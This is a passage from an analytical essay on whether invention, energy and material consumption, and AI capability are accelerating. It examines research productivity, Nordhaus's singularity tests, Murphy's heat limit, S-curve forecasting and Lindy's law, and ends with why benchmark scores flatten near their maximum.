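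*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on the question, lists a 2025 study of 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, in which Petersen and colleagues concluded that after controls the trend in disruptiveness was "at the level of noise." According to the inventory, they left out papers with very few references or very many citations, which may have removed some of the most disruptive work. The larger studies it covers also found the steepest decline between 1945 and 1990, before the period Petersen and colleagues studied. That timing is a fair defense of the historical decline, but it makes the CD index weak evidence that science is slowing down now.

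### How progress can get harder without slowing down

Bloom and colleagues measure progress per researcher, while Kurzweil measures total progress. If each researcher achieves half as much, total progress stays the same when the number of researchers doubles and speeds up when it triples. So a single field can accelerate as it gains money and people. Park and colleagues, for example, cite several studies that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields such as AI and fetal surgery.

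Kurzweil and Bloom also agree more than their titles suggest, since both describe progress that depends on inputs that keep growing. In Kurzweil's equation, rising spending drives the acceleration. Bloom and colleagues are more pessimistic about what the spending buys, because they found that the chip industry needed rising effort just to keep a steady pace.

Research inputs can't grow like that indefinitely. If chipmakers needed another 18-fold increase to continue Moore's law for as long again, they would need 324 times the research effort of the early 1970s, while competing with other fields for the same people. One industry can keep this up for a long time by taking a larger share of the world's researchers, but total research effort can't grow faster than the population forever unless machines take over some of the work.

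François Chollet, an AI researcher, went further in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), arguing that science progresses only linearly even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Early researchers in a field make the easy, important discoveries, and each discovery multiplies the effort needed for the next. If every discovery takes twice as much work as the last and the workforce doubles every ten years, discoveries arrive at a steady rate of one per decade. If the workforce stops growing, each discovery takes twice as long as the one before.

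His evidence is mostly impressionistic. He doubts that physics advanced more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before, despite having far more physicists. Computers in 2012 were about a million times faster than in 1960, but he thought knowledge of computer science was only a few times broader. It's hard to know what "a few times broader" means, and the answer might depend on the units. Chip density, for instance, grew exponentially, but its progress was linear if each doubling counts as one step. Each doubling took roughly 13 percent more researchers than the last.

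Chollet also simulated 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random difficulty. Researchers arrived one after another, and each picked the most valuable discoveries they had the energy for. The first researcher contributed 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246. He interpreted this as an exponential decline.

The simulation supports the claim that progress gets harder, but not the claim that exponential effort yields only linear progress. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, which grow roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. Under that rule, four times the effort yields twice the progress. Exponentially growing effort would therefore still yield exponential progress until the pool of discoveries began to run out, though progress would take twice as long to double as effort. Chollet wrote that he hadn't tested the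 model against data and that readers should treat it as something from "a random blog."

Kurzweil and Chollet mainly disagree about what happens when a field has few advances left to make. Kurzweil expects a new technology to take over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Chollet replies that new fields are discoveries too, and that people find the most fruitful ones first, so opening a new field also gets harder. The five computing technologies support Kurzweil's view, at least within one industry, while slower productivity growth across the economy supports Chollet's.

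### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus asked what economic statistics would look like if a singularity were approaching. He defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, fast enough to double output in under four years. Cheap computing alone isn't enough to cause this, since people need food and factories need materials, energy and workers. Whether growth could get that fast depends on how easily computing can replace those other things.

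Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily firms can replace labor with computing. If computing becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labor and firms respond by using more than 10 percent more of it per worker, the elasticity is above 1. Computing then takes up a growing share of what firms spend on production. Because it improves quickly and can help produce more of itself, the whole economy grows faster and faster. If the elasticity is below 1, spending shifts toward whatever computers can't replace, and better computers eventually add little to growth.

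In one simulation, Nordhaus held the number of workers constant, let technology improve by 10 percent a year and set the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. In year 80, wages were rising by 200 percent a year, even though nearly all income went to the owners of capital. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a comment on an earlier version, points out that the rate of innovation in this model never changes. Economic growth could therefore accelerate without invention speeding up, because machines had become good enough substitutes for people.

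Nordhaus ran six tests of this mechanism on American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015:

| What he measured | Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How easily capital replaces labor | Elasticity above 1 | Unclear: close to 1 |
| Total factor productivity | Growth speeds up | Failed: slower since 1970 |
| Capital's share of national income | Rises | Passed: up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
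| Capital compared with output | Rises faster and faster | Failed: fell slowly after 1960 |
| Computers, software and similar assets as a share of all capital | Rises | Passed, though the share of computer equipment had recently fallen |
| Productivity outside information technology | Speeds up, if official figures miss digital gains in the inputs other firms buy | Failed: no broad speed-up |

Even the tests that passed did not indicate that rapid growth is near. In the simulation, growth reaches 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of national income. If the trend since 2000 continues, the United States would reach that share in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Extending the trend in the share of information capital gave a date more than a century away. Economists also disagree about why capital's share has risen, and some of the increase may come from housing or from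 errors in the statistics.

Nordhaus also tested whether consumers spend a growing share of their budgets on the things that technology makes cheaper. If they did, fast-improving industries would come to dominate the economy and growth would rise. He compared 89 categories of American spending since 1929 and found a slight tendency for spending to shift away from these things, which has slowed growth by around 0.1 percent a year.

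Nordhaus (2021) published the final version in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. In its introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, he still tentatively concludes that the singularity is "not near." But the results in the table predate today's AI systems, and straight-line extrapolation is a poor guide to a process that is supposed to speed up. The results are good evidence that computers had not set off runaway growth by 2015, but much weaker evidence about what has happened since.

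Some of the tests are also better than others at showing whether an AI boom has sped up invention. If firms spend heavily on data centers, information capital will make up more of the capital stock, and total capital may rise relative to output, even if the new machines aren't worth the money. Output per worker can also rise simply because each worker has more equipment. Total factor productivity is a better guide because it subtracts the contribution of that equipment. If it grew faster for several years, including in industries that don't make chips or software, that would be much stronger evidence that invention was speeding up again.

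## Can consumption keep growing?

The popular claim is that consumption, like invention, keeps getting faster. "Consumption" can mean physical throughput, which is the energy people use and the materials they mine, cut or harvest. It can also mean the money value of what people buy, or the amount of computation machines do. These can move in different directions. A household that replaces its records with a streaming subscription may buy more music with less plastic, while servers do more calculations.

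### Are energy and material use accelerating?

World energy demand has grown sixfold over the past 75 years and the world economy 14-fold, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). For energy, that averages about 2.4 percent a year, or a doubling every 29 years. Energy use is at a record and still rising, but its growth has slowed. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts growth at 1.3 percent for 2025, while the Energy Institute puts it at 1.7 percent. Growth averaged 1.4 percent a year over the preceding decade, according to Burger's *Global energy demand up 1.3% in 2025, electricity demand up by 3%* (2026), and at that rate demand takes 50 years to double.

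The IEA's total for 2025 was 655 exajoules, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). That is an average of about 21 terawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts per person, roughly the power of an electric kettle running continuously. The population more than tripled over those 75 years, so energy use per person not quite doubled. It now grows by only about half a percent a year.

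Electricity use, by contrast, grew by 3 percent in 2025, and the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.6 percent in 2026 and 3.8 percent in 2027. That would be an acceleration, though electricity use grew about twice as fast in the 1960s. Some of the growth comes from electricity replacing other fuels. An electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol car, so switching to one raises electricity use but lowers total energy use.

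The United Nations' International Resource Panel estimated in *Global Resources Outlook 2024* that yearly extraction of materials, including sand, ores, fuels, crops and timber, rose from about 31 billion tonnes in 1970 to about 107 billion in 2024. Extraction grew by an average of 2.3 percent a year, and rose from roughly 8 to 13 tonnes per person. Growth sped up in the 2000s, when China was rapidly building cities and railways, and then slowed again. The series looks like exponential growth with a bump, and is very different from the hyperbolic curve that once fitted world population.

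### Murphy's limit on energy growth

Even steady exponential growth can't go on forever. Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, worked through an example in a 2011 blog post, *Galactic-Scale Energy*. He assumed that energy use grows 2.3 percent a year, partly because that rate multiplies it by ten every century, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

Starting from today's 20 terawatts or so, energy use would reach 200 terawatts after one century, 2,000 after two and 20,000 after three. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. The time needed to reach that figure is

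t = ln(120,000 / 20) / ln(1.023) ≈ 383 years

If the energy came from solar panels, people would by then be using all the sunlight the planet absorbs, including the light that grows their food. Fusion or some undiscovered source wouldn't get around the problem, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. To get rid of twice as much heat, Earth would therefore have to become about 19 percent hotter on the absolute scale, which would take the average surface temperature from 15°C to around 70°C. A century earlier, when human energy use was a tenth of absorbed sunlight, waste heat alone would already have warmed the planet by about 7°C. (These are rough figures that ignore effects such as melting ice.)

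The exact ceiling makes little difference. If the planet could handle ten times as much heat, growth at 2.3 percent a year could continue for one more century. The growth rate matters more. At the recent rate of 1.4 percent a year, energy use would take about 630 years to match absorbed sunlight. Moving industry into space would avoid overheating Earth, but at 2.3 percent a year, human energy use would equal the Sun's total output in about 1,350 years.

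So energy use on Earth can't grow by a fixed percentage forever, even with new technology. But that limit has very little bearing on this century. Growth of 2.3 percent a year would bring energy use to about 43 terawatts by 2060, less than a two-thousandth of absorbed sunlight. Any limit that takes effect within decades has to come from something narrower, such as climate change, poorer ores or the time it takes to build power stations. Murphy's calculation therefore doesn't conflict with a forecast that machines will overtake people by 2045.

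### Can value grow without more energy?

Economists usually reply that economic growth doesn't have to mean physical growth. A better medicine can be worth far more than an older one and weigh the same. When output grows faster than resource use, economists call it decoupling. Decoupling is relative if resource use still grows, and absolute if it falls.

The designer Buckminster Fuller called doing more with less "ephemeralization," and the idea was popular with people who write about accelerating change. Heylighen argues in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* that competition drives it, because whoever produces the same thing with less effort or material tends to win, and the others must copy them or disappear. He also thinks the process speeds itself up, since it frees time and energy for research. His examples include farming, where the real price of food fell by 75 percent in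 half a century, and a chip in an electronic toy that may have more computing power than the whole world had in 1960.

The examples are good evidence that each unit of output needs fewer resources, but they don't show that total resource use falls. Heylighen accepts that people use many resources at an unsustainable rate. Worldwide, energy use has grown, though more slowly than output. The Energy Institute's figures imply that a unit of output takes 57 percent less energy than it did 75 years ago, but total energy use is six times as high. Supplies of oil, coal, gas, nuclear, wind and solar all reached new highs in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* (2026).

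Studies of individual countries are a little more encouraging. Haberl and colleagues (2020) reviewed 835 papers on decoupling and found that relative decoupling was common, while absolute decoupling was rare and mostly involved carbon emissions. Vogel and Hickel (2023) found that 11 rich countries had cut their emissions while their economies grew, even after counting the emissions from making their imports. But carbon is the easiest case, because solar panels can replace a coal plant without anyone using less electricity. According to the Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), the IEA expects energy-related emissions to fall from 38.7 billion tonnes in 2025 to 36.2 billion in 2035 if governments carry out their announced policies. It expects electricity generation to rise by 36 percent over the same decade. Murphy's limit would still apply with solar and wind power,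 because it concerns heat rather than carbon.

Critics of decoupling also point to the rebound effect, in which people respond to greater efficiency by using more. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that Britain's coal use had risen as steam engines improved, because better engines made steam power cheap enough for new purposes. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that if AI causes explosive economic growth, the extra activity would probably far exceed any savings from efficiency. That goes further than the evidence on ordinary efficiency gains. Brockway and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies of whole economies and concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings, which would still leave some of them. But the growth O'Neill and colleagues describe is far outside the range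 of those studies, so past evidence can't really settle whether they are right.

If energy use stopped growing, the economy could still grow by about 1.1 percent a year, provided that value per unit of energy kept rising at its average pace of the past 75 years. To grow at 3 percent a year for the 383 years in Murphy's example, it would have to get about 80,000 times as much value from each unit of energy.

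Murphy thinks this can't go on indefinitely. In *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012), he argues that energy would become such a tiny part of a growing economy that one person could buy all of it. Since everyone needs energy, its price would rise long before then, keeping its share of spending above some minimum. This seems right, but it doesn't mean growth must stop. Energy could stay at, say, 5 percent of spending while its price rose along with the rest of the economy. Whether growth continues depends on how easily people can replace energy with design, skill or knowledge. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, as when computing can't replace labor in Nordhaus's tests, a fixed supply of energy eventually caps output. If it is 1 or more, value can keep growing. We don't know which case applies, because nobody has centuries of data on an economy with flat energy use.

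### What *The Limits to Growth* projected

The most famous warning of a nearer limit is *The Limits to Growth*, which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues (1972) wrote for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business leaders. The team built a computer model called World3, in which population, industry, food, non-renewable resources and pollution affect one another, often after long delays.

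In the "standard run," people carry on much as before. Miners use up the richest deposits first, so industry must put more and more of its capital into extraction. Eventually too little is left to replace worn-out machines. Industrial output per person peaks early in the twenty-first century, then falls along with food production and health care. Later the population declines as death rates rise. When Meadows and colleagues doubled the supply of resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. Collapse did not occur when they assumed that people deliberately held population and industrial output steady. They presented the runs as patterns of behavior, not as forecasts for particular years.

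Several researchers have since compared the model with what happened. Graham Turner (2008) found that thirty years of data followed the standard run fairly closely. Gaya Herrington (2021) compared newer data with four scenarios and found that the best matches were the one with doubled resources and the one with very rapid technological progress. Growth stops within a couple of decades in both, but only the doubled-resources run then collapses. Nebel and colleagues (2023) adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data and again got a collapse, with most of the peaks slightly higher and a few years later than in the original.

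These results are a fair answer to the claim that the book has already been proved wrong, but they are much weaker evidence that a collapse is coming. Almost all the data come from a period when everything was still growing, and the scenarios are hard to tell apart in that period, just as an exponential is hard to tell from the early part of an S-curve. The model also lumps all non-renewable resources into a single stock, with no prices to encourage people to switch from a scarce metal to a common one. Nordhaus made a similar complaint in 1973 about an earlier model from the same family. The case for collapse would be much stronger if industrial output had peaked and kept falling because resources had become expensive to extract, but world energy and material use are still rising.

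### Machines as consumers

Data centers, the buildings full of servers that run the internet and AI, used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, according to the IEA. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the agency projected 950 for 2030. Its November 2026 outlook raises this to 1,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). In 2025, data centers used somewhat under 2 percent of the world's 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity and around 0.3 percent of all energy. The IEA expects their share of electricity to reach about 3 percent by 2030.

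Even the amount of electricity data centers use now is uncertain. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* reports the Energy Institute's estimate for 2025 as 788 terawatt-hours, over 60 percent higher than the IEA's. On either estimate, data centers use a small share of the world's electricity, but they accounted for half of the growth in United States electricity use in 2025.

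AI data centers are an extreme case of total energy use rising even as efficiency improves. The IEA says that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, yet AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Simple text queries account for little of the increase. Replacing every conventional internet search in the world with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But making videos, reasoning at length or carrying out multi-step tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. Only part of the increase is rebound in Jevons's sense, since people are also buying services that didn't exist before.

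The projected doubling by 2030 implies growth of about 15 percent a year. At that rate, data centers would use as much electricity by the mid-2050s as the world does now, and their power use would reach Murphy's 120,000 terawatts in a little over a century. Long before then, data centers would have to grow more slowly or become most of the economy. The IEA expects shortages of chips and power equipment to slow their growth in the next few years.

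AI could also change energy use indirectly. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 percent. If companies widely adopted known uses of AI, they could save over 13 exajoules a year by then, about 3 percent of the energy that reaches final users. The two effects are about the same size, and both are small compared with the sixfold increase in energy use since the mid-20th century.

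### Does demand from machines remove the limit of human appetite?

Consumption might also stop growing because people have enough. This already happens with particular goods. Heylighen points out that in rich countries the problem with food is now overabundance, and many people try to eat less. With population growth slowing as well, demand could level off without any physical shortage.

Demand for energy doesn't seem close to levelling off. In hot developing countries outside China, fewer than one household in five has an air conditioner, according to UA.News' *Cooling demand surpasses heating demand for first time* (2026). The IEA expects cooling to add 1,700 terawatt-hours to world electricity use by 2035, a larger yearly increase than it expects from data centers up to 2030.

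It is also hard to know whether appetite has an overall limit, because people who have enough of one thing often start buying another. O'Neill and colleagues cite evidence that once people's needs are met, extra income adds little to their wellbeing. But people may keep buying things that don't make them happier. Supporters of "effective accelerationism," a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible, hold that human wants are infinite and that intelligence and energy use should drive each other upward without end. The energy claim conflicts with Murphy's calculation. The claim about wants may be roughly true if consumption is measured in money, because there's always something better to buy.

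Demand for computation can keep growing even after people run out of time to use the results themselves. A person can read only so many reports and watch only so many videos, but can pay for any number of programs that search for drugs or test designs all night, without looking at most of the output. By 2027, a single server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

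The IEA notes that data centers have become too expensive for technology companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so building more of them depends on investors expecting a return. Today that return comes mostly from selling things to people and firms, and if customers stopped wanting more, much of this construction would stop too. It could continue only if owners kept reinvesting in machines that mainly supplied other machines. Nothing in economics rules that out. Demand would then no longer depend on how much people could eat, watch or wear, although the machines would still give off heat.

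## Can anyone tell in advance where a growth curve will flatten?

Murphy's heat limit means that growth in energy use must end, but it could continue for centuries first. Anyone who expects a trend to flatten within decades has to identify a nearer limit, and the shape of the curve alone may be enough to do that. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve, and that one that already looks explosive can grow by at most about another factor of ten. If he is right, we can rule out a singularity by 2045 without studying chips or brains.

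The first half of the argument is mathematical. Take a logistic curve A with ceiling K and the exponential E that matches it at the start, and count time t from the inflection point:

A = K / (1 + e^(−kt))

E = K e^(kt)

Dividing the first by the second gives

A/E = 1 / (1 + e^(kt)) = 1 − A/K

The percentage by which the logistic curve falls below the exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At 13 percent of the ceiling, the logistic is 13 percent below the exponential, or equivalently, the exponential is 15 percent above the logistic. Modis thinks most people would notice a gap of that size. A curve that still looks exponential has therefore reached no more than 13 percent of its ceiling, and can still grow by a factor of at least 1/0.13, or about 7.7.

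That is a minimum, and the maximum comes from a comparison with trees. A seedling less than a tenth of its final height is still vulnerable to rabbits, and Modis thinks that a growth process below 10 percent of its potential can't have a serious impact on society. By that reasoning, a trend that is already transforming society has passed 10 percent and can grow at most tenfold. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis writes that he can't think of any trend that would be alarming if it grew by another factor of 7 to 10.

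The weak point is the comparison with a seedling, and without it only the minimum remains. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and some processors now have about 100 million times as many. Yet by 1971 computers were already running airline reservations and had helped to land people on the Moon. Modis remarks in passing that a few centimeters might seem unimaginably large to a cell in the seedling's roots, and dismisses this as a distorted point of view. But that point of view is the relevant one for people wondering what a technology will do to them.

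In a comment printed with Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Vinge wrote that the critical question is what level of computation and software would produce superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. If machines were already close to that level, even a sevenfold improvement might be enough.

### Why early data don't show the ceiling

Suppose two quantities each start at 1 and at first double every year. Both follow logistic curves, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 10,000.

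| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 126 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 |

After three years the curves differ by about 6 percent, although one ceiling is a hundred times as high as the other. By the time the difference is obvious, the curve with the lower ceiling has risen a good part of the way to it.

A forecaster could try to work out the ceiling from the slowdown in growth. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve is g = k(1 − A/K), so

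K = A / (1 − g/k)

When the first quantity reaches 8, its growth rate is 8 percent below its initial value, and dividing 8 by 0.08 gives the correct ceiling, 100. If errors in the data make the fall look like 3 percent, the estimate becomes 267, and if they make it look like 13 percent, it becomes 62. If they hide the fall, there seems to be no ceiling at all. When the quantity reaches 50, errors of 5 percentage points give estimates between 91 and 111, but half the growth is over by then.

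Real data are harder to forecast from, because nobody knows the initial growth rate exactly either. For total American oil production, one of Modis's own examples, an exponential fitted the record about as well as an S-curve until 1951, when the S-curve had reached about 20 percent of its ceiling.

S-curves fitted to world population can flatten at very different times depending on the years of data used. Modis shows one, fitted to the years 1900 to 2009, that flattens during this century. Another, fitted to the years 0 to 2000, approaches a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700. He gives the second ceiling a margin of error of up to 75 percent and doesn't treat it as a serious forecast, though he thinks further waves of population growth are possible.

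### When one S-curve follows another

The ceiling is often a limit of one particular technology. If engineers find a replacement as its growth flattens, the overall curve can keep rising in steps, each one an S-curve.

The airspeed record rose this way for decades. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander describes how propellers gave way to turbojets and then to ramjets, which topped out at about 3,500 km/h. The record has stayed there because nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster. Faster flight was physically possible, since the X-15, an American rocket plane launched from a bomber, had flown at twice that speed in 1967. But it was an expensive research craft that could fly under its own power for only a minute or two, and rockets never became the next step for ordinary aircraft.

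In computing, the succession has continued within integrated circuits, the latest of Kurzweil's five technologies. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found that the density of transistors on Intel's processors rose in six waves between 1959 and 2013. In each wave, density increased at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly at all for at least three. Someone looking at three years of data from one of those pauses could have concluded that Moore's law was over.

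Modis accepts that S-curves follow one another, but he argues that the slow periods between them give society time to adjust. He adds that the whole series may itself be following a larger S-curve. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and the waves stopped when there were none left to find.

In a reply also printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says he thinks the physics of matter and energy allows computing per dollar to improve trillions of times more before it reaches a limit, roughly as much as it has improved already. He also notes that software improves separately from hardware. A planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of 43,000 in that speedup, and faster processors for a factor of 1,000.

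So they agree that there is a larger ceiling but disagree about its height. Physics fixed the ceiling for stable elements. If Kurzweil is right about the physics of computation, the physical limit for computers is so far off that something else, such as money, would probably stop the series first.

### How have forecasts of flattening turned out?

Modis deserves credit for making forecasts that others can check. For Moore's law, he started with Gordon Moore's expectation of about three more generations of chips. Three doublings would be an eightfold increase, but Modis expected a smaller one because the slowdown would be gradual. He then fitted an S-curve to Intel's processors, requiring it to level off by the late 2020s.

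Intel's largest Itanium processor of 2010 had about 2 billion transistors, so a factor of 8 would put the ceiling near 16 billion. Nvidia's latest processor has 227 billion, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers*, and its Rubin graphics chip has 336 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because Modis plotted Intel's processors, and manufacturers now often join several pieces of silicon in one package. Those differences can hardly explain why Nvidia's processor has 14 times as many transistors as the ceiling allows. Between 2010 and 2026 the count doubled about every 2.3 years, only a little slower than Moore's two years.

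His internet forecast did no better. Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, declared the boom years over, with 68 percent of people online in the United States, 45 percent in Europe and 8 percent elsewhere. Ipsos' *Internet Adoption Slowing*, a survey of 12 large markets, also found a slowdown, with user growth dropping from 20 percent in 2004 to 5 percent in 2005. In the 2012 chapter he put the ceilings at 72 percent for the United States, about 67 percent for the European Union and 33 percent for everyone else within ten years. He expected another wave, though, after a lull of about a decade.

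According to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technology, 76 percent of the world's people, or 6.3 billion, are online in 2026. Even if everyone in the United States and the European Union were online, about 73 percent of the rest of the world would have to be too. Modis was right that the poorest countries would need much longer, since the figure in low-income countries is still 32 percent. But his general rule would have served him better than his fitted curves. His 2005 percentages imply just under a billion users, about 15 percent of humanity, and the number is now between six and seven times as large.

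Another of his methods uses how long each version of a product lasts. In his model, lifetimes are longest in the middle of an S-curve and shorten towards the end. He took Windows XP as the midpoint because it had lasted longer than any other version of Windows, and he expected this line of growth to end by the late 2020s. Windows 10 later lasted even longer than XP.

Alexander adds two failures by official forecasters. He writes that the *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA's main annual report, showed new solar installations leveling off year after year while they kept growing. The UN has repeatedly expected falling birth rates to stabilize in countries where they kept falling. Both are fair examples of forecasters repeatedly predicting a leveling-off too early, though he oversimplifies the solar case. Installations barely grew in 2018, after China cut its subsidies, and the IEA presents its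 figures as scenarios based on government policy. Alexander's top example is a sigmoid fitted to AI time horizons, discussed below.

It's too early to tell whether the most ambitious forecast of this kind is right. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, model the history of AI as the sum of three S-curves, one for each wave of enthusiasm since the 1950s. They fitted the model to a running count of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. In their forecast, the third wave grows fastest around 2024 and levels off between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. A count of AI papers gave similar dates.

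The model explains 99.96 percent of the variation, but a running total is usually smooth and easy to fit. The data also end just before the midpoint of the third wave, when estimates of a ceiling are still unreliable. Moreover, the data barely distinguish a coming plateau from a coming singularity. Jin and colleagues also tried a formula of the type that Johansen and Sornette had used for world population, in which growth speeds up toward a critical date, and it explained 99.95 percent of the variation. On a standard measure that penalizes models for extra parameters, the two scored 168.6 and 168.9, practically a tie, although the three S-curves fitted the small early numbers better.

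The model does not measure what AI systems can do, either. The number of systems could level off because a few companies build most of the important ones, even if each new system is far more capable than the last. The fitted curve for papers on language processing also grows fastest in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT.

### Forecasters who were right

A list of embarrassing forecasts is a biased sample, because people remember the ones that failed. Some forecasts have succeeded, including one by Modis. He fitted an S-curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988, when many people feared that the disease would keep spreading exponentially. The curve leveled off in the 1990s at 2.3 percent of all deaths, and by his account the figures up to 1998 matched it. He attributes the leveling off to society's subconscious control over such threats, which is hard to test. A simpler explanation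 is that new infections had already peaked in the mid-1980s, and deaths followed years later.

He was also right to distrust the exponential version of his historical milestones. On that curve, world-changing events would come every six days by 2022, and change would become infinite less than a year later. His own S-curve puts the next milestone in 2033, so its success may depend on whether later historians count AI in the 2020s as a milestone.

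Two older cases are more impressive because the forecasters knew something about the limit. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert estimated that the United States would eventually produce between 150 and 200 billion barrels of oil, and calculated that yearly output would peak between about 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned that if chips kept using more power, they would soon produce as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. Clock speeds, which had been climbing for decades, stalled a few years later at just under 4 gigahertz, and the fastest have not doubled since.

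In both cases another S-curve followed. Fracking opened up oil that Hubbert hadn't counted, and American output passed its 1970 peak in 2018. Chipmakers put several processor cores on each chip, so computers kept getting faster even though their clocks did not. Knowing the limit of one method helped these forecasters predict quite well when it would end, but did little to help them predict what would replace it.

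Moore also had trouble predicting when progress in chips would slow. In 1995 he expected five more generations of chips, and many years later he still expected three more. He knew as much as anyone about the next obstacles, but engineers kept getting around them.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but he objects when people use this as a reason to expect flattening now. He thinks it is best to understand the process behind the growth, as with an epidemic, where forecasters can estimate how fast the disease spreads and how many people are left to catch it. When nobody understands the process, he recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already.

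He explains it with geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because a visitor would have to arrive in the last tiny fraction of a long wait. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is likely.

To turn this into a probability, suppose that a person comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that is already over is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. For a trend that has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least x more is

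a / (a + x)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it stops sooner is about 22 percent. It has a 50 percent chance of lasting at least seven more years and a 10 percent chance of lasting at least 63 more. He writes that the trend should continue for seven more years "on average," but he must mean the median. The mean of this distribution is infinite, because very long trends still have a small but significant probability.

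The 22 percent figure depends on the starting date. Measured from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the trend is 14 years old and the figure falls to 12.5 percent. Starting with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 raises it to about 33 percent. Alexander admits that the choice of 2019 is somewhat arbitrary, but these numbers are close enough that it doesn't change his general conclusion.

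The assumption of a random moment is more of a problem. When von Foerster and colleagues published their formula in 1960, the acceleration of world population had lasted at least 360 years. Lindy's law would have given it less than a 3 percent chance of ending within a decade, but it did end within that time. The acceleration could not have lasted another 360 years, because the formula reaches infinity in 2026. The rule does better on the internet. In 2005 the web had been popular for about 12 years, so the rule gave a 36 percent chance of 21 more years of growth, which is what happened. Two cases can't establish how reliable the rule is, but the population example shows that it can mislead badly when a trend is using up the conditions that sustain it.

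The rule also assumes that a trend's age is best measured in years. Suppose researchers double their effort every year. Next year they will put in as much effort as in the field's whole history, and within two years the total will be four times today's. If we measure the trend's age by that total effort, Lindy's law gives progress only a 1/4 chance of surviving the next two years, so the chance that it stops sooner is 75 percent instead of 22 percent.

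Alexander's main demand is still reasonable. Someone who says that AI will stop improving before it reaches a particular level should either offer a model of why or explain what is wrong with Lindy's law as a default. But that default gives only even odds of seven more years of growth, which is not a confident forecast that it will continue. A forecaster must also know whether progress depends more on time or on effort before choosing between 22 and 75 percent, and the rule was meant to work without that kind of knowledge about the process.

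## Is AI capability still accelerating?

Lindy's law leaves out the details of AI progress, but researchers have measured some of them for years. They usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that many AI systems attempt. But benchmark scores are a poor guide to acceleration because they can't exceed 100 percent.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, ran out of room in 14 months. The best AI system solved about 5 percent of the problems in July 2025 and 97.6 percent in September 2026. (The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problem set in between.) Suppose that ability rose at a perfectly steady rate over those months, so that the odds of solving a problem grew by the same factor every month. The score would have followed this path:

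| Months since July 2025 | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 3.5 | 22% |
| 7 | 59% |
| 10.5 | 89% |
| 14 | 97.6% |
| 17.5 | 99.5% |

Ability rises at the same rate throughout, but the score gains 37 points in one three-and-a-half-month period and about 2 points in the last such period. A score may therefore flatten near its maximum because of the test rather than because AI progress has slowed.

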